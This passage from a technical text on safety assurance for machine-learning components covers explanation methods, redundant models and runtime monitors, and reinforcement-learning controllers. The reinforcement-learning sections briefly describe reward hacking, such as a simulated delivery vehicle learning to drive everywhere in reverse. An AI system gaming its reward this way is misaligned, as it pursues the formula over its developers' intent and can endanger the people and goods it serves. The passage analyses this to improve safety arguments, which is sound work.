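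- A concept-based method measures how much a concept that people have defined, such as "octagonal", matters to the output.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a detector's score for "stop sign" is 0.1 when the input has neither the colour nor the shape of a sign, 0.3 with the colour alone, 0.5 with the shape alone and 0.9 with both. The colour adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added after the shape, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.3. The shape gets 0.5 by the same calculation. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

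Attribution and counterfactual methods explain models that are already trained and usually too complex to understand directly. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, repeat Rudin's objection that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it.

### Where an explanation could enter the argument

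An explanation can help to check that a model uses relevant features. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes two flawed models. Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks peculiar to each hospital's X-rays. Caruana and colleagues studied a model that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of complications, because it did not account for the aggressive care they usually receive. A list of that model's most important features might have looked reasonable, because asthma is relevant and the error was in the direction of its effect.

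Explanations can also expose flaws in the training data. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. If a detector misses a half-hidden sign, the most influential examples may have wrong labels or show only signs in full view.

After deployment, an explanation might help a human overseer decide whether to accept an output, or help an investigator find out why a system caused harm. Projects need explanations for different purposes. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot permit any accident and so may put more weight on predicting the model's behaviour beforehand.

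### Ward and Habli's pattern

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, turn these choices into a GSN pattern. Shortened, it looks like this:

- Goal: {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in {context}.
  - Strategy: argue over method, context and format.
    - Goal: The method is right.
      - Goal: It gives the type of explanation that the top goal requires.
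      - Goal: It is sufficiently faithful to what the model does.
    - Goal: The explanation is available at the right time, in the right setting and to the right audience.
    - Goal: Its format suits that audience.

Ward and Habli apply their assurance case pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, and they normally work in the same order. Ward and Habli call this method faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's own structure. That is true of the step between the networks, but neither network has been explained, so a clinician who sees a wrong map still cannot tell why the network produced it.

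Faithfulness is harder to argue for explanations of a finished model. Ward and Habli list three known problems: the methods do not capture causes, they cannot choose between very different explanations that fit equally well, and their results can change greatly after a tiny change to the input. The pattern's top goal is also about interpretability rather than safety. An author who uses the pattern needs to connect it to a hazard, and can do this in the first step, which asks why the project needs interpretability.

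### A ventilator model

Jia and colleagues built a partial safety argument for a network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can force staff to put it back urgently, and removing it late prolongs the risk of pneumonia. They chose the network for its performance and explained it afterwards. Its area under the curve was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree.

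Jia and colleagues trained one version of their model with patients for whom removal of the breathing tube had failed and one without, then examined a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. Influence functions showed that three of the 15 training records that most harmed the prediction came from failed removals. Jia and colleagues left such patients out of the training data. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision, although they also had medical reasons for it. In service, nobody can exclude the patients for whom removal will fail, so the verification data should include them.

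An attribution method ranked the features by their average importance across the whole data set. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. This ranking agreed with published evidence and with clinicians' expectations. But as in the asthma case, a ranking by importance doesn't show whether a feature pushes the prediction the wrong way, and an average can hide a group of patients for whom the model relies on different features.

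Finally, they generated three counterfactuals for one patient. They report that at least five of the 25 features had to change before the prediction flipped, and treat this as a sign of robustness for that patient. This is weak evidence, because the method searches for nearby records and may miss a nearer one that also flips the prediction, which only a proof could rule out.

The same counterfactuals raise a doubt that seems more useful, which is that the network may partly be predicting what the staff are about to do. All three change the ventilator's mode, lower a pressure setting and add a successful breathing trial, steps staff often take when they are already preparing to remove the tube. A developer could check for this by scoring the network only on patients for whom staff had not yet begun to prepare.

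In the safety argument, the explanations support claims about how the model was trained, how robust it is, and whether its predictions rest on clinically valid factors. Jia and colleagues leave the robustness goal unfinished because they examined only one patient. They do not think explanations can help show that the software is built correctly, and they conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own.

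### How far this carries over to vehicles and robots

The ventilator model, like the AI Clinician, advises someone who has time to read an explanation and reject the advice. A driver who has to take control of a moving car may barely have time to steady it, let alone read an explanation. Ward and Habli suggest that an autonomous vehicle may need to provide one only after an incident. A warehouse robot that stops and asks a person for help is much more like the hospital systems, because the person can take time to read an explanation.

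Clinicians could judge a ranking of 25 named inputs, but a camera frame consists of millions of unnamed numbers. A saliency map may highlight a stop sign without showing whether the colour, the shape or the pole behind it mattered. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted regions may not match concepts meaningful to people, and prefer concept-based methods for images. A car developer would then have to choose the concepts, and would learn nothing about a shortcut that nobody had defined as a concept.

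The eye-disease system's structure transfers better. If a car's planning program receives only a list of detected objects, engineers can inspect the list to tell whether an error came from a sign missing from it or from a bad plan. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, has no such intermediate list. Its developer can train it to output one as well, but the steering need not depend on it, so the network could list a cyclist and still drive as if the road were empty.

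Research on autonomous driving has proposed many uses for explanations but has tested few of them for safety. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) identified five contributions of explainable AI, including interpretable monitoring and interpretable validation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) noted that automotive researchers had "not yet rigorously explored" the safety benefits and consequences of explanations in end-to-end driving.

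Incident investigation looks like the most practical use of explanations on the road. Suppose a car drives past a dirty stop sign, and its records show that the detector never found the sign. Engineers with the recorded frames and the same software version can remove the dirt from the images and run the detector again. If it now finds the sign, dirt contributed to the miss. The British government decided that its draft safety principles for automated vehicles did not need a separate principle for explainability, but the Department for Transport says the wider framework includes an independent investigation function. Investigators would need the frames and the software version to repeat such a test.

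### Whether explanations describe the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

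Randomising the network's layers changed the maps made from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and those made by a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM gave the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. Two other methods were harder to judge. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Someone checking by eye could have accepted these maps.

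According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), passing the randomisation check is a necessary condition for any explanation method. Researchers still apply the check to newer image models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It takes little enough compute that a developer can run it on the network in the safety case, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation map is accurate.

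The accuracy of an explanation is difficult to measure because faithfulness has several definitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes tests that remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the prediction drops, and others that check whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Methods designed to make the scores add up pass the second kind automatically. In the SHAP example, assigning the whole 0.8 to the sky would also pass. A safety case that reports a faithfulness score should therefore specify which test was used.

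*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 internal features of a language model. For a linear classifier, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects and −0.054 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. These results may not apply to camera networks, but a method that got directions wrong would not have helped with the asthma model.

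### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people understand it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heat map marked the part of each curve that decided its class, and the researchers shifted the map to make it less correct.

| Overlap of the heat map with the deciding part | Average share of correct predictions |
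|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two rows was too uncertain to interpret, but at 70% overlap the maps had lost most of their value. Even with perfect maps, some participants predicted well and others stayed near chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, so a reviewer's satisfaction is poor evidence when nobody knows how correct the maps are. The participants had only 20 practice curves, so engineers who work with a detector every day may do better.

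Explanations that seem helpful can also increase trust in wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a language model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer was correct. For 36% of questions, participants found the reasoning unhelpful and trusted the answer less, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong. One format did better than the others. Participants rated it helpful 72.4% of the time, and in those cases they were the most accurate and the least likely to trust a wrong answer. This supports the separate goal for format in Ward and Habli's pattern.

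People can find errors when they have something to check an explanation against. Some participants assessing factual claims in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found the AI's mistakes by comparing its explanations with the evidence. A reviewer can usually check a saliency map only against an expectation of which parts of the input it should highlight. Simplified explanations can also lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model, according to research cited in *Explanation Navigator* (2026).

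A developer could measure how often reviewers catch a real weakness. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) provides a suitable design, in which participants look for the ranges where a model trained on thinned-out data differs most from one trained on the full data. For the stop-sign detector, a team could remove most of the half-hidden signs from a copy of the training data, train a detector on it, and count how many reviewers find the resulting weakness using explanations.

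### Using explanations in the safety case

When reviewers find no shortcuts in a model, the strength of that evidence depends on their catch rate, the share of shortcuts they would notice. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a detector relies on a shortcut, such as the look of the junction, and reviewers with saliency maps would notice half of such shortcuts. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6%. If they would notice only one in ten, it falls only to 4.5%. The developer can't claim either figure without measuring the catch rate.

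A review that finds no problems in the saliency maps does not put an upper limit on how often the detector fails, because a network can attend to exactly the right pixels and still read a speed limit of 30 as 80. If 300 randomly chosen maps all centre on the sign, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of maps would centre elsewhere, but it does not bound the detector's error rate.

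A saliency map that suggests a fault needs much less supporting evidence to be useful than one that suggests the model works correctly, because engineers can test for the fault directly. If the map for a stop-sign detector highlights the junction instead of the sign, an engineer can paint the sign out of the photograph and run the detector again. If the detector still reports a stop sign, it doesn't need the sign in that picture, whether or not the map was faithful. The team can then record this result in the safety case as a defeater for the claim that the verification data are sufficient. The defeater stays there until the team has collected pictures of similar junctions without signs and dealt with any problems they reveal.

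If the review finds nothing, a defensible claim would be "Reviewers found no reliance on the background in 2,000 verification images. Their method passed the randomisation tests on this network, and they used it to find 14 of 20 planted shortcuts." The numbers are invented, but a developer could measure each of them. The claim belongs at an assurance claim point on the test results, as a reason to expect them to hold on new streets. The team still needs independent test approaches to limit the rate of missed signs.

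## Redundant models and runtime monitors

If tests, proofs and reviews show that a learned component fails more often than the system can tolerate, developers often add a second model that does the same job, or a runtime monitor that takes over when the first model goes wrong. The safety case then needs a claim about how often both fail on the same occasion, which is much harder to support than it looks.

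### Why two weaker models might be enough

Suppose a car may miss a pedestrian in at most one encounter in a million. A single detector would need 3 million independent encounters without a miss to demonstrate this under the 3/n bound. If the car has two detectors that fail independently, and reacts when either one reports a pedestrian, each may miss one encounter in 1,000, because 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million. Each detector would then need about 3,700 encounters without a miss, slightly more than the 3,000 given by the 3/n bound, because either one could pass its test by luck.

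Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, made the same calculation for German roads. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. With two independent subsystems, it takes 52 million.

The saving disappears quickly if the errors are correlated. If each subsystem fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

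P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

For the two pedestrian detectors, a correlation of only 0.01 gives 0.00001 + 0.000001, which is eleven times the permitted rate.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The idea predates its use in machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Its advocates argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind this argument, that the versions fail independently.

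Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

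The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

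About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people get them wrong. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

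The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independent failures would predict. They did not claim that it is useless, and the experiment does not show that. Some proponents of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

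In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by 12 language models for 224 problems fail independently. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the versions came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

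### Difficult inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even when nobody copied anybody. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs met in service, this gives

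P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. The first term is the joint failure rate if programs failed independently, and the variance adds to it.

For example, suppose each version fails half the time on the same 2% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails 1% of the time. Both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is fifty times the 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. The variance in failure probability across inputs is 0.49%, which accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

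The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is clearly untrue of camera images. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested, for example, found far fewer people in fog than on clear days.

Adding program versions to a majority vote helps less than one would expect. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of two in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. Extra versions can even do harm, because on an input that 60% of all programs get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

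The formula gives an average over pairs drawn from one population, so a particular pair can do better, and a developer can try to choose such a pair. If the two models come from different populations, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the added term becomes the covariance Cov(θ₁, θ₂). When the two difficulties are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the figure calculated by assuming independence is correct. This is the best theoretical reason for using different sensors, since low sun, for example, is hard for a camera but makes no difference to a radar.

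### Shared errors in neural networks

In N-version machine learning, the versions are trained models. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes the basic form, in which three models classify the same image and the system outputs the class chosen by the majority.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of small networks made errors together, on handwritten letters and on small colour photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the weight initialisation method. Only the training data made much difference. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming both networks have the average error rate.

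| Task | Training data | Correlation of errors | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 7.7% |
| Photographs | Different | 0.66 | 33.9% | 26% | 11.5% |

Training the networks on different data lowered the correlation between their errors but also made the networks less accurate. As a result, both were wrong on the same letter as often as before, and on the same photograph more often. A developer who reports only the correlation in a safety case could therefore present a worse system as an improvement, so the safety case should report the joint failure rate.

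Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the inputs by the networks' confidence. In the most confident eighth, the correlation was at least 0.99, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. An extra penalty in training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a toy version of different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently than the other measures, but not nearly enough to cut testing as much as independence would allow.

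Their finding about architecture is weak evidence, because the two architectures differed by a single layer. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared much more varied detectors in a driving simulator and measured the share of objects, including phantom ones, that every version got wrong. One detector with one camera got 19.4% wrong. The same detector on five cameras, mounted within 1.2 metres of each other, got 9.7% wrong from every camera. Five different detectors on one camera were all wrong on the same 4.4%. Among pairs, two detectors of the same family (YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n) were both wrong on about 16% of objects, and two from different families (FCOS and SSD) on about 7%.

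These shares assume a judge that always picks the right version. A real system needs a voting rule, and with one the gain was small. When Nagao and Machida accepted an object that at least half of the five detectors reported, the mean average precision was 0.559, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector. Using four detectors raised it to 0.609, slightly above the best single detector.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more in their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend as models became more capable. Both studies concern language models, so they only raise the possibility that detectors follow the same trend.

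### Separate sensor channels

Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance and automated driving systems to carmakers, builds one picture of the surroundings from cameras alone and a second from radar and lidar, a design it calls "True Redundancy". It argues that it can validate each channel separately with far less driving than validating the combined system would take.

Since even a weak correlation would undo most of that saving, the argument needs several claims besides the two failure rates:

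- Goal: The car fails to register a road user less than once in {N} hours.
  - Goal: Each channel alone registers road users at the stated rate. (Separate tests of each channel)
  - Goal: The car reacts when either channel registers one. (Integration tests)
  - Goal: No fault in a shared part can disable both channels unnoticed. (Analysis of common causes)
  - Goal: In conditions that are hard for both channels, joint failures are rare enough. (Joint results for each condition)

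The first goal rules out feeding data from all the sensors into a single network. Gottschalk and colleagues count such a network as one system, which a developer must test directly.

Common causes of failure are easy to neglect because the sensors look so different. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), redundancy works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring. It can break down when software delays or freezes the data before the channels are combined, or when a calibration fault shifts positions while each sensor still appears to work normally. Shared training labels are another common cause. If labellers worked only from camera images, both the camera network and the lidar network may have learned to ignore people the labellers could not see.

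The fourth goal is the hardest. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, showed that test drives can establish the reliability of redundant sensors if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Berk (2018) left the study of that dependence to future work. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion for conventional software at the highest reliability levels. Estimating sensor reliability from the sensors' agreement, without labelled data, is also difficult. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field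 Tests without Reference Truth*, tried this on Waymo data and got close estimates, but the results were not robust to the choice of parameters.

So a developer cannot avoid the testing problem by measuring independence. The team has to make an engineering argument instead. It lists everything that could defeat both channels, such as heavy spray, a power fault or a wrong timestamp, and then removes each cause or limits the operational design domain. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers already do this rather than rely on chance to make their designs fail differently. Such an argument can justify some reduction in testing, but I would not expect it to justify multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

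### A simple component that overrides a complex one

Redundancy is easier to argue for when a system can respond safely to disagreement between its redundant parts. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran two programs and compared them. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the programs disconnected the slat and flap control, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right. A car on a motorway has no response as safe as a red signal, because stopping in a live lane is hazardous.

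A runtime monitor uses the same idea, but pairs a complex network that drives with a much simpler component that can override it. For instance, a short program could read the radar directly and brake whenever the car would hit something within two seconds. Engineers can assure that program with the methods used for conventional software. Shields for learned controllers work similarly.

The argument then relies on the monitor for the most dangerous errors:

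- Goal: A dangerous output from the network does not lead to harm.
  - Goal: The monitor detects dangerous outputs in time. (Tests on real and injected failures)
  - Goal: The fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor can trigger it. (Closed-loop proof or track tests)
  - Goal: Whatever makes the network fail does not also disable the monitor. (Analysis of common causes)

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of the main channel's errors. Better engineering cannot remove this limit. A radar monitor would detect a stationary lorry that the network had missed, but it cannot read a stop sign. The safety case should therefore list the network's dangerous errors and identify which ones the monitor covers. The rest need the same evidence as they would without a monitor.

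For the errors a monitor covers, the rate of undetected failures is the network's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the monitor misses. That share has to be measured on occasions when the network failed, because a monitor that works 99.9% of the time on ordinary roads may work much less often in the spray that confused the network. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures, a team needs about 300 independent failures, all caught. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours, collecting them takes about 300,000 hours of driving. Engineers can inject failures much faster, for instance by deleting pedestrians from the network's output, but then they have to argue that the deleted pedestrians resemble the ones the network really misses.

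Out-of-distribution monitors such as SMIRK's need a different claim, that the network's errors occur mostly on unfamiliar inputs. This claim failed for SMIRK's road worker, and a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs, such as a kind of object mislabelled throughout the training data. The right response to an unfamiliar object also depends on whether a driver is present. SMIRK's detector cancelled braking when an object looked unfamiliar, which made sense only because a driver was there to brake. A driverless car should usually slow down when it meets an unfamiliar object ahead.

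### Missed detections and false alarms

Every rule for combining two components trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians and each report a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes. The ranges below run from independent errors to errors that always coincide.

| The car brakes when | Pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector reports a pedestrian | 0.25% to 5% | 2% to 1% |
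| Both detectors report one | 9.75% to 5% | 0.01% to 1% |

Redundancy can sharply reduce only the error that requires both detectors to be wrong. The other error stays the same or nearly doubles, so a safety case that reports the 0.25% also has to account for the 2%.

A runtime monitor can cause crashes through false alarms, and it checks so often that even a low false alarm rate adds up. For example, if a fleet drives a million hours, its network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and one in ten of those failures causes a crash, there would be 100 crashes without a monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures would reduce that to 10. But if it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, the fleet would also brake unnecessarily 360,000 times. If one in 10,000 of those stops causes a rear-end crash, that adds 36 crashes, for a total of 46.

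The monitor has more than halved the crashes, but it now causes most of those that remain. A more sensitive monitor that catches 95% of failures at three times the false alarm rate would miss fewer failures, but total crashes would rise to 113, more than with no monitor.

False alarms belong in the hazard analysis as well as in the monitor's test report, because unnecessary braking can cause harm. The safety case needs a limit on unnecessary braking, derived from that harm, and a goal that the monitor stays within the limit in each operating condition. The limit depends on the fallback, which is the action the vehicle takes after an alarm. Easing off the accelerator for a second does little harm when the alarm is false, so a developer can let a sensitive monitor trigger that response and reserve full braking for alarms that a second sensor confirms.

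## Arguments for controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The learned components described so far mostly recognise things, such as signs and pedestrians. Some developers also let a network steer the machine, and they often train it by reinforcement learning. At each step the network, called the agent, receives a state (for example, sensor readings), chooses an action and receives a reward, a number computed by a formula that the developers have written. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

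maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In constrained training, the developers also define a cost cₜ for each step, such as 1 for every step in a dangerous place, and require

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

A limit on expected cost applies only to the average over many runs. A policy could meet a limit of 20 with no cost in nine runs and a cost of 200 in the tenth.

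### Why the supervised pattern does not fit

AMLAS calls for labelled data sets, which reinforcement learning lacks because nobody knows the right action for every state. A tester often can't judge a single action either, because safety depends on the whole sequence of actions. For example, turning left past an obstacle is safe only if the vehicle can also avoid whatever comes next.

A policy's actions also affect which states it encounters. A policy that takes corners wide will meet more kerbs than one that takes them tightly, whereas a sign detector's mistakes do not change which signs stand beside the road. Finally, an agent may earn a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking.

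### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the six stages of AMLAS to these conditions as AMLAS-RL. They apply it to a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods across an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where radiation, for instance, might damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speeds of the two wheels.

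Stage 1 is the same as in AMLAS, and gives three safety requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The last requirement, read literally, could mean a 10% chance of avoiding the obstacle. In the later checks, it is a collision probability of at most 0.1 per mission, which would still allow a 65% chance of at least one collision in ten missions. The limit of 20 steps came from a hazard study, but Imrie and colleagues attribute the 0.6 only to domain knowledge.

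Here, the engineers don't need to translate the vehicle's requirements into separate ones for the policy in Stage 2, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. They only mark the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the aim of reaching the goal, because training will have to trade the limits off against that aim.

Stage 3 changes most. It produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three data sets, and the developers do not see the verification plan. The four data properties now apply to the simulator and how the team uses it. Accuracy requires the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics, and completeness requires it to cover the operating environment. Relevance requires simulated inputs that match those of the deployed sensors. Balance requires a training plan that makes the agent explore widely and return to states where appropriate.

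A good simulator doesn't ensure good coverage, because the agent may never visit the difficult states. The states it visits depend partly on the reward, which the developers write only in Stage 4. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between stages and leave it to future work. In the meantime, an assessor could ask for a record of the states the agent visited in training.

In Stage 4 the team trained two networks together, one that chooses actions and one that estimates their long-term value. The reward was proportional to progress towards the goal, minus 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The team did not use constrained training, so the training did not enforce the limits.

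In Stage 5 a separate team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. The team also ran 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain, a simplified model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, and analysed the chain with the program PRISM.

| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near an obstacle | Markov chain |
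|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally complies but fails the first two requirements when it starts near an obstacle, and they advise returning to Stage 3.

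The evidence for compliance is weaker than it appears in the table. With 500 trials, the 95% interval for the 60.8% success rate runs from about 56% to 65%, so the vehicle may or may not meet the first requirement. The 57.6% result could also be due to chance. The evidence on the collision limit is stronger, because the random trials put the rate clearly below 10%. For starts near an obstacle, however, the upper end of the interval is about 11%.

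The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team reported only averages. If 90% of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and the rest spent 110, the average would be 15.5, which is within the limit even though one mission in ten exceeded it. Constrained training would not have solved this, because it also limits an average. The team should have reported the share of missions above 20 steps.

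About a third of the random trials ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. The step count stops at that point, but the goods on a vehicle stranded in a radiation zone would remain exposed until somebody fetched it, a case that none of the three requirements covers.

The Markov chain adds little independent support because it comes from the same policy in the same simulator. PRISM's results are exact for the chain, but the chain's probabilities are estimates. The published properties swap the labels for "goal" and "collision", so as written they require collisions in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula mistakenly subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the software had neither error, but in a safety case an assessor should check the formulas in the files that the team ran.

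Stage 6 would have tested the policy in the complete delivery system, and the log of erroneous behaviour would have recorded sequences of states. The vehicle did not reach this stage because it failed verification.

### The reward as a source of hazards

The first requirement is that the vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out, but the reward has no term for energy, and energy is not among the policy's 48 inputs. Training episodes could last 500 steps, twice what the energy supply allows. The policy was therefore trained on a task where arriving after 400 steps was almost as good as arriving after 100. This may explain some of the stranded vehicles, though Imrie and colleagues do not analyse them. They do give another example of reward hacking, a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

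A reward formula belongs in the hazard analysis, like any other design decision. The safety case could include the goal "Behaviour that earns a high reward is not hazardous", supported by a review of recorded journeys and by measurements that are not part of the reward, such as the distribution of time spent in unsafe zones.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) look for such behaviour by adapting STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from control actions. Because a network has no separate parts to analyse, they divide the mission into phases, train the policy on the whole mission, and test it on each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow actuators. They tested a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest and has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. When it flew around a single tree, its success rate was 100% in calm air, 95% in a wind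 of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

The analysis produces an operating limit, which becomes a context in the safety case. It also produces a list of changes to the training, in this case stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report whether the changes worked.

Their evidence does not support their conclusion that the original policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres allowed. If they flew 20 trials at 4.5 metres per second, as they did in calm air, one failure puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 22%.

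### Falling back to a safe state

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, had earlier proposed an argument for systems that continue to learn in service. Shortened, it is:

- Goal G1: The system is acceptably safe.
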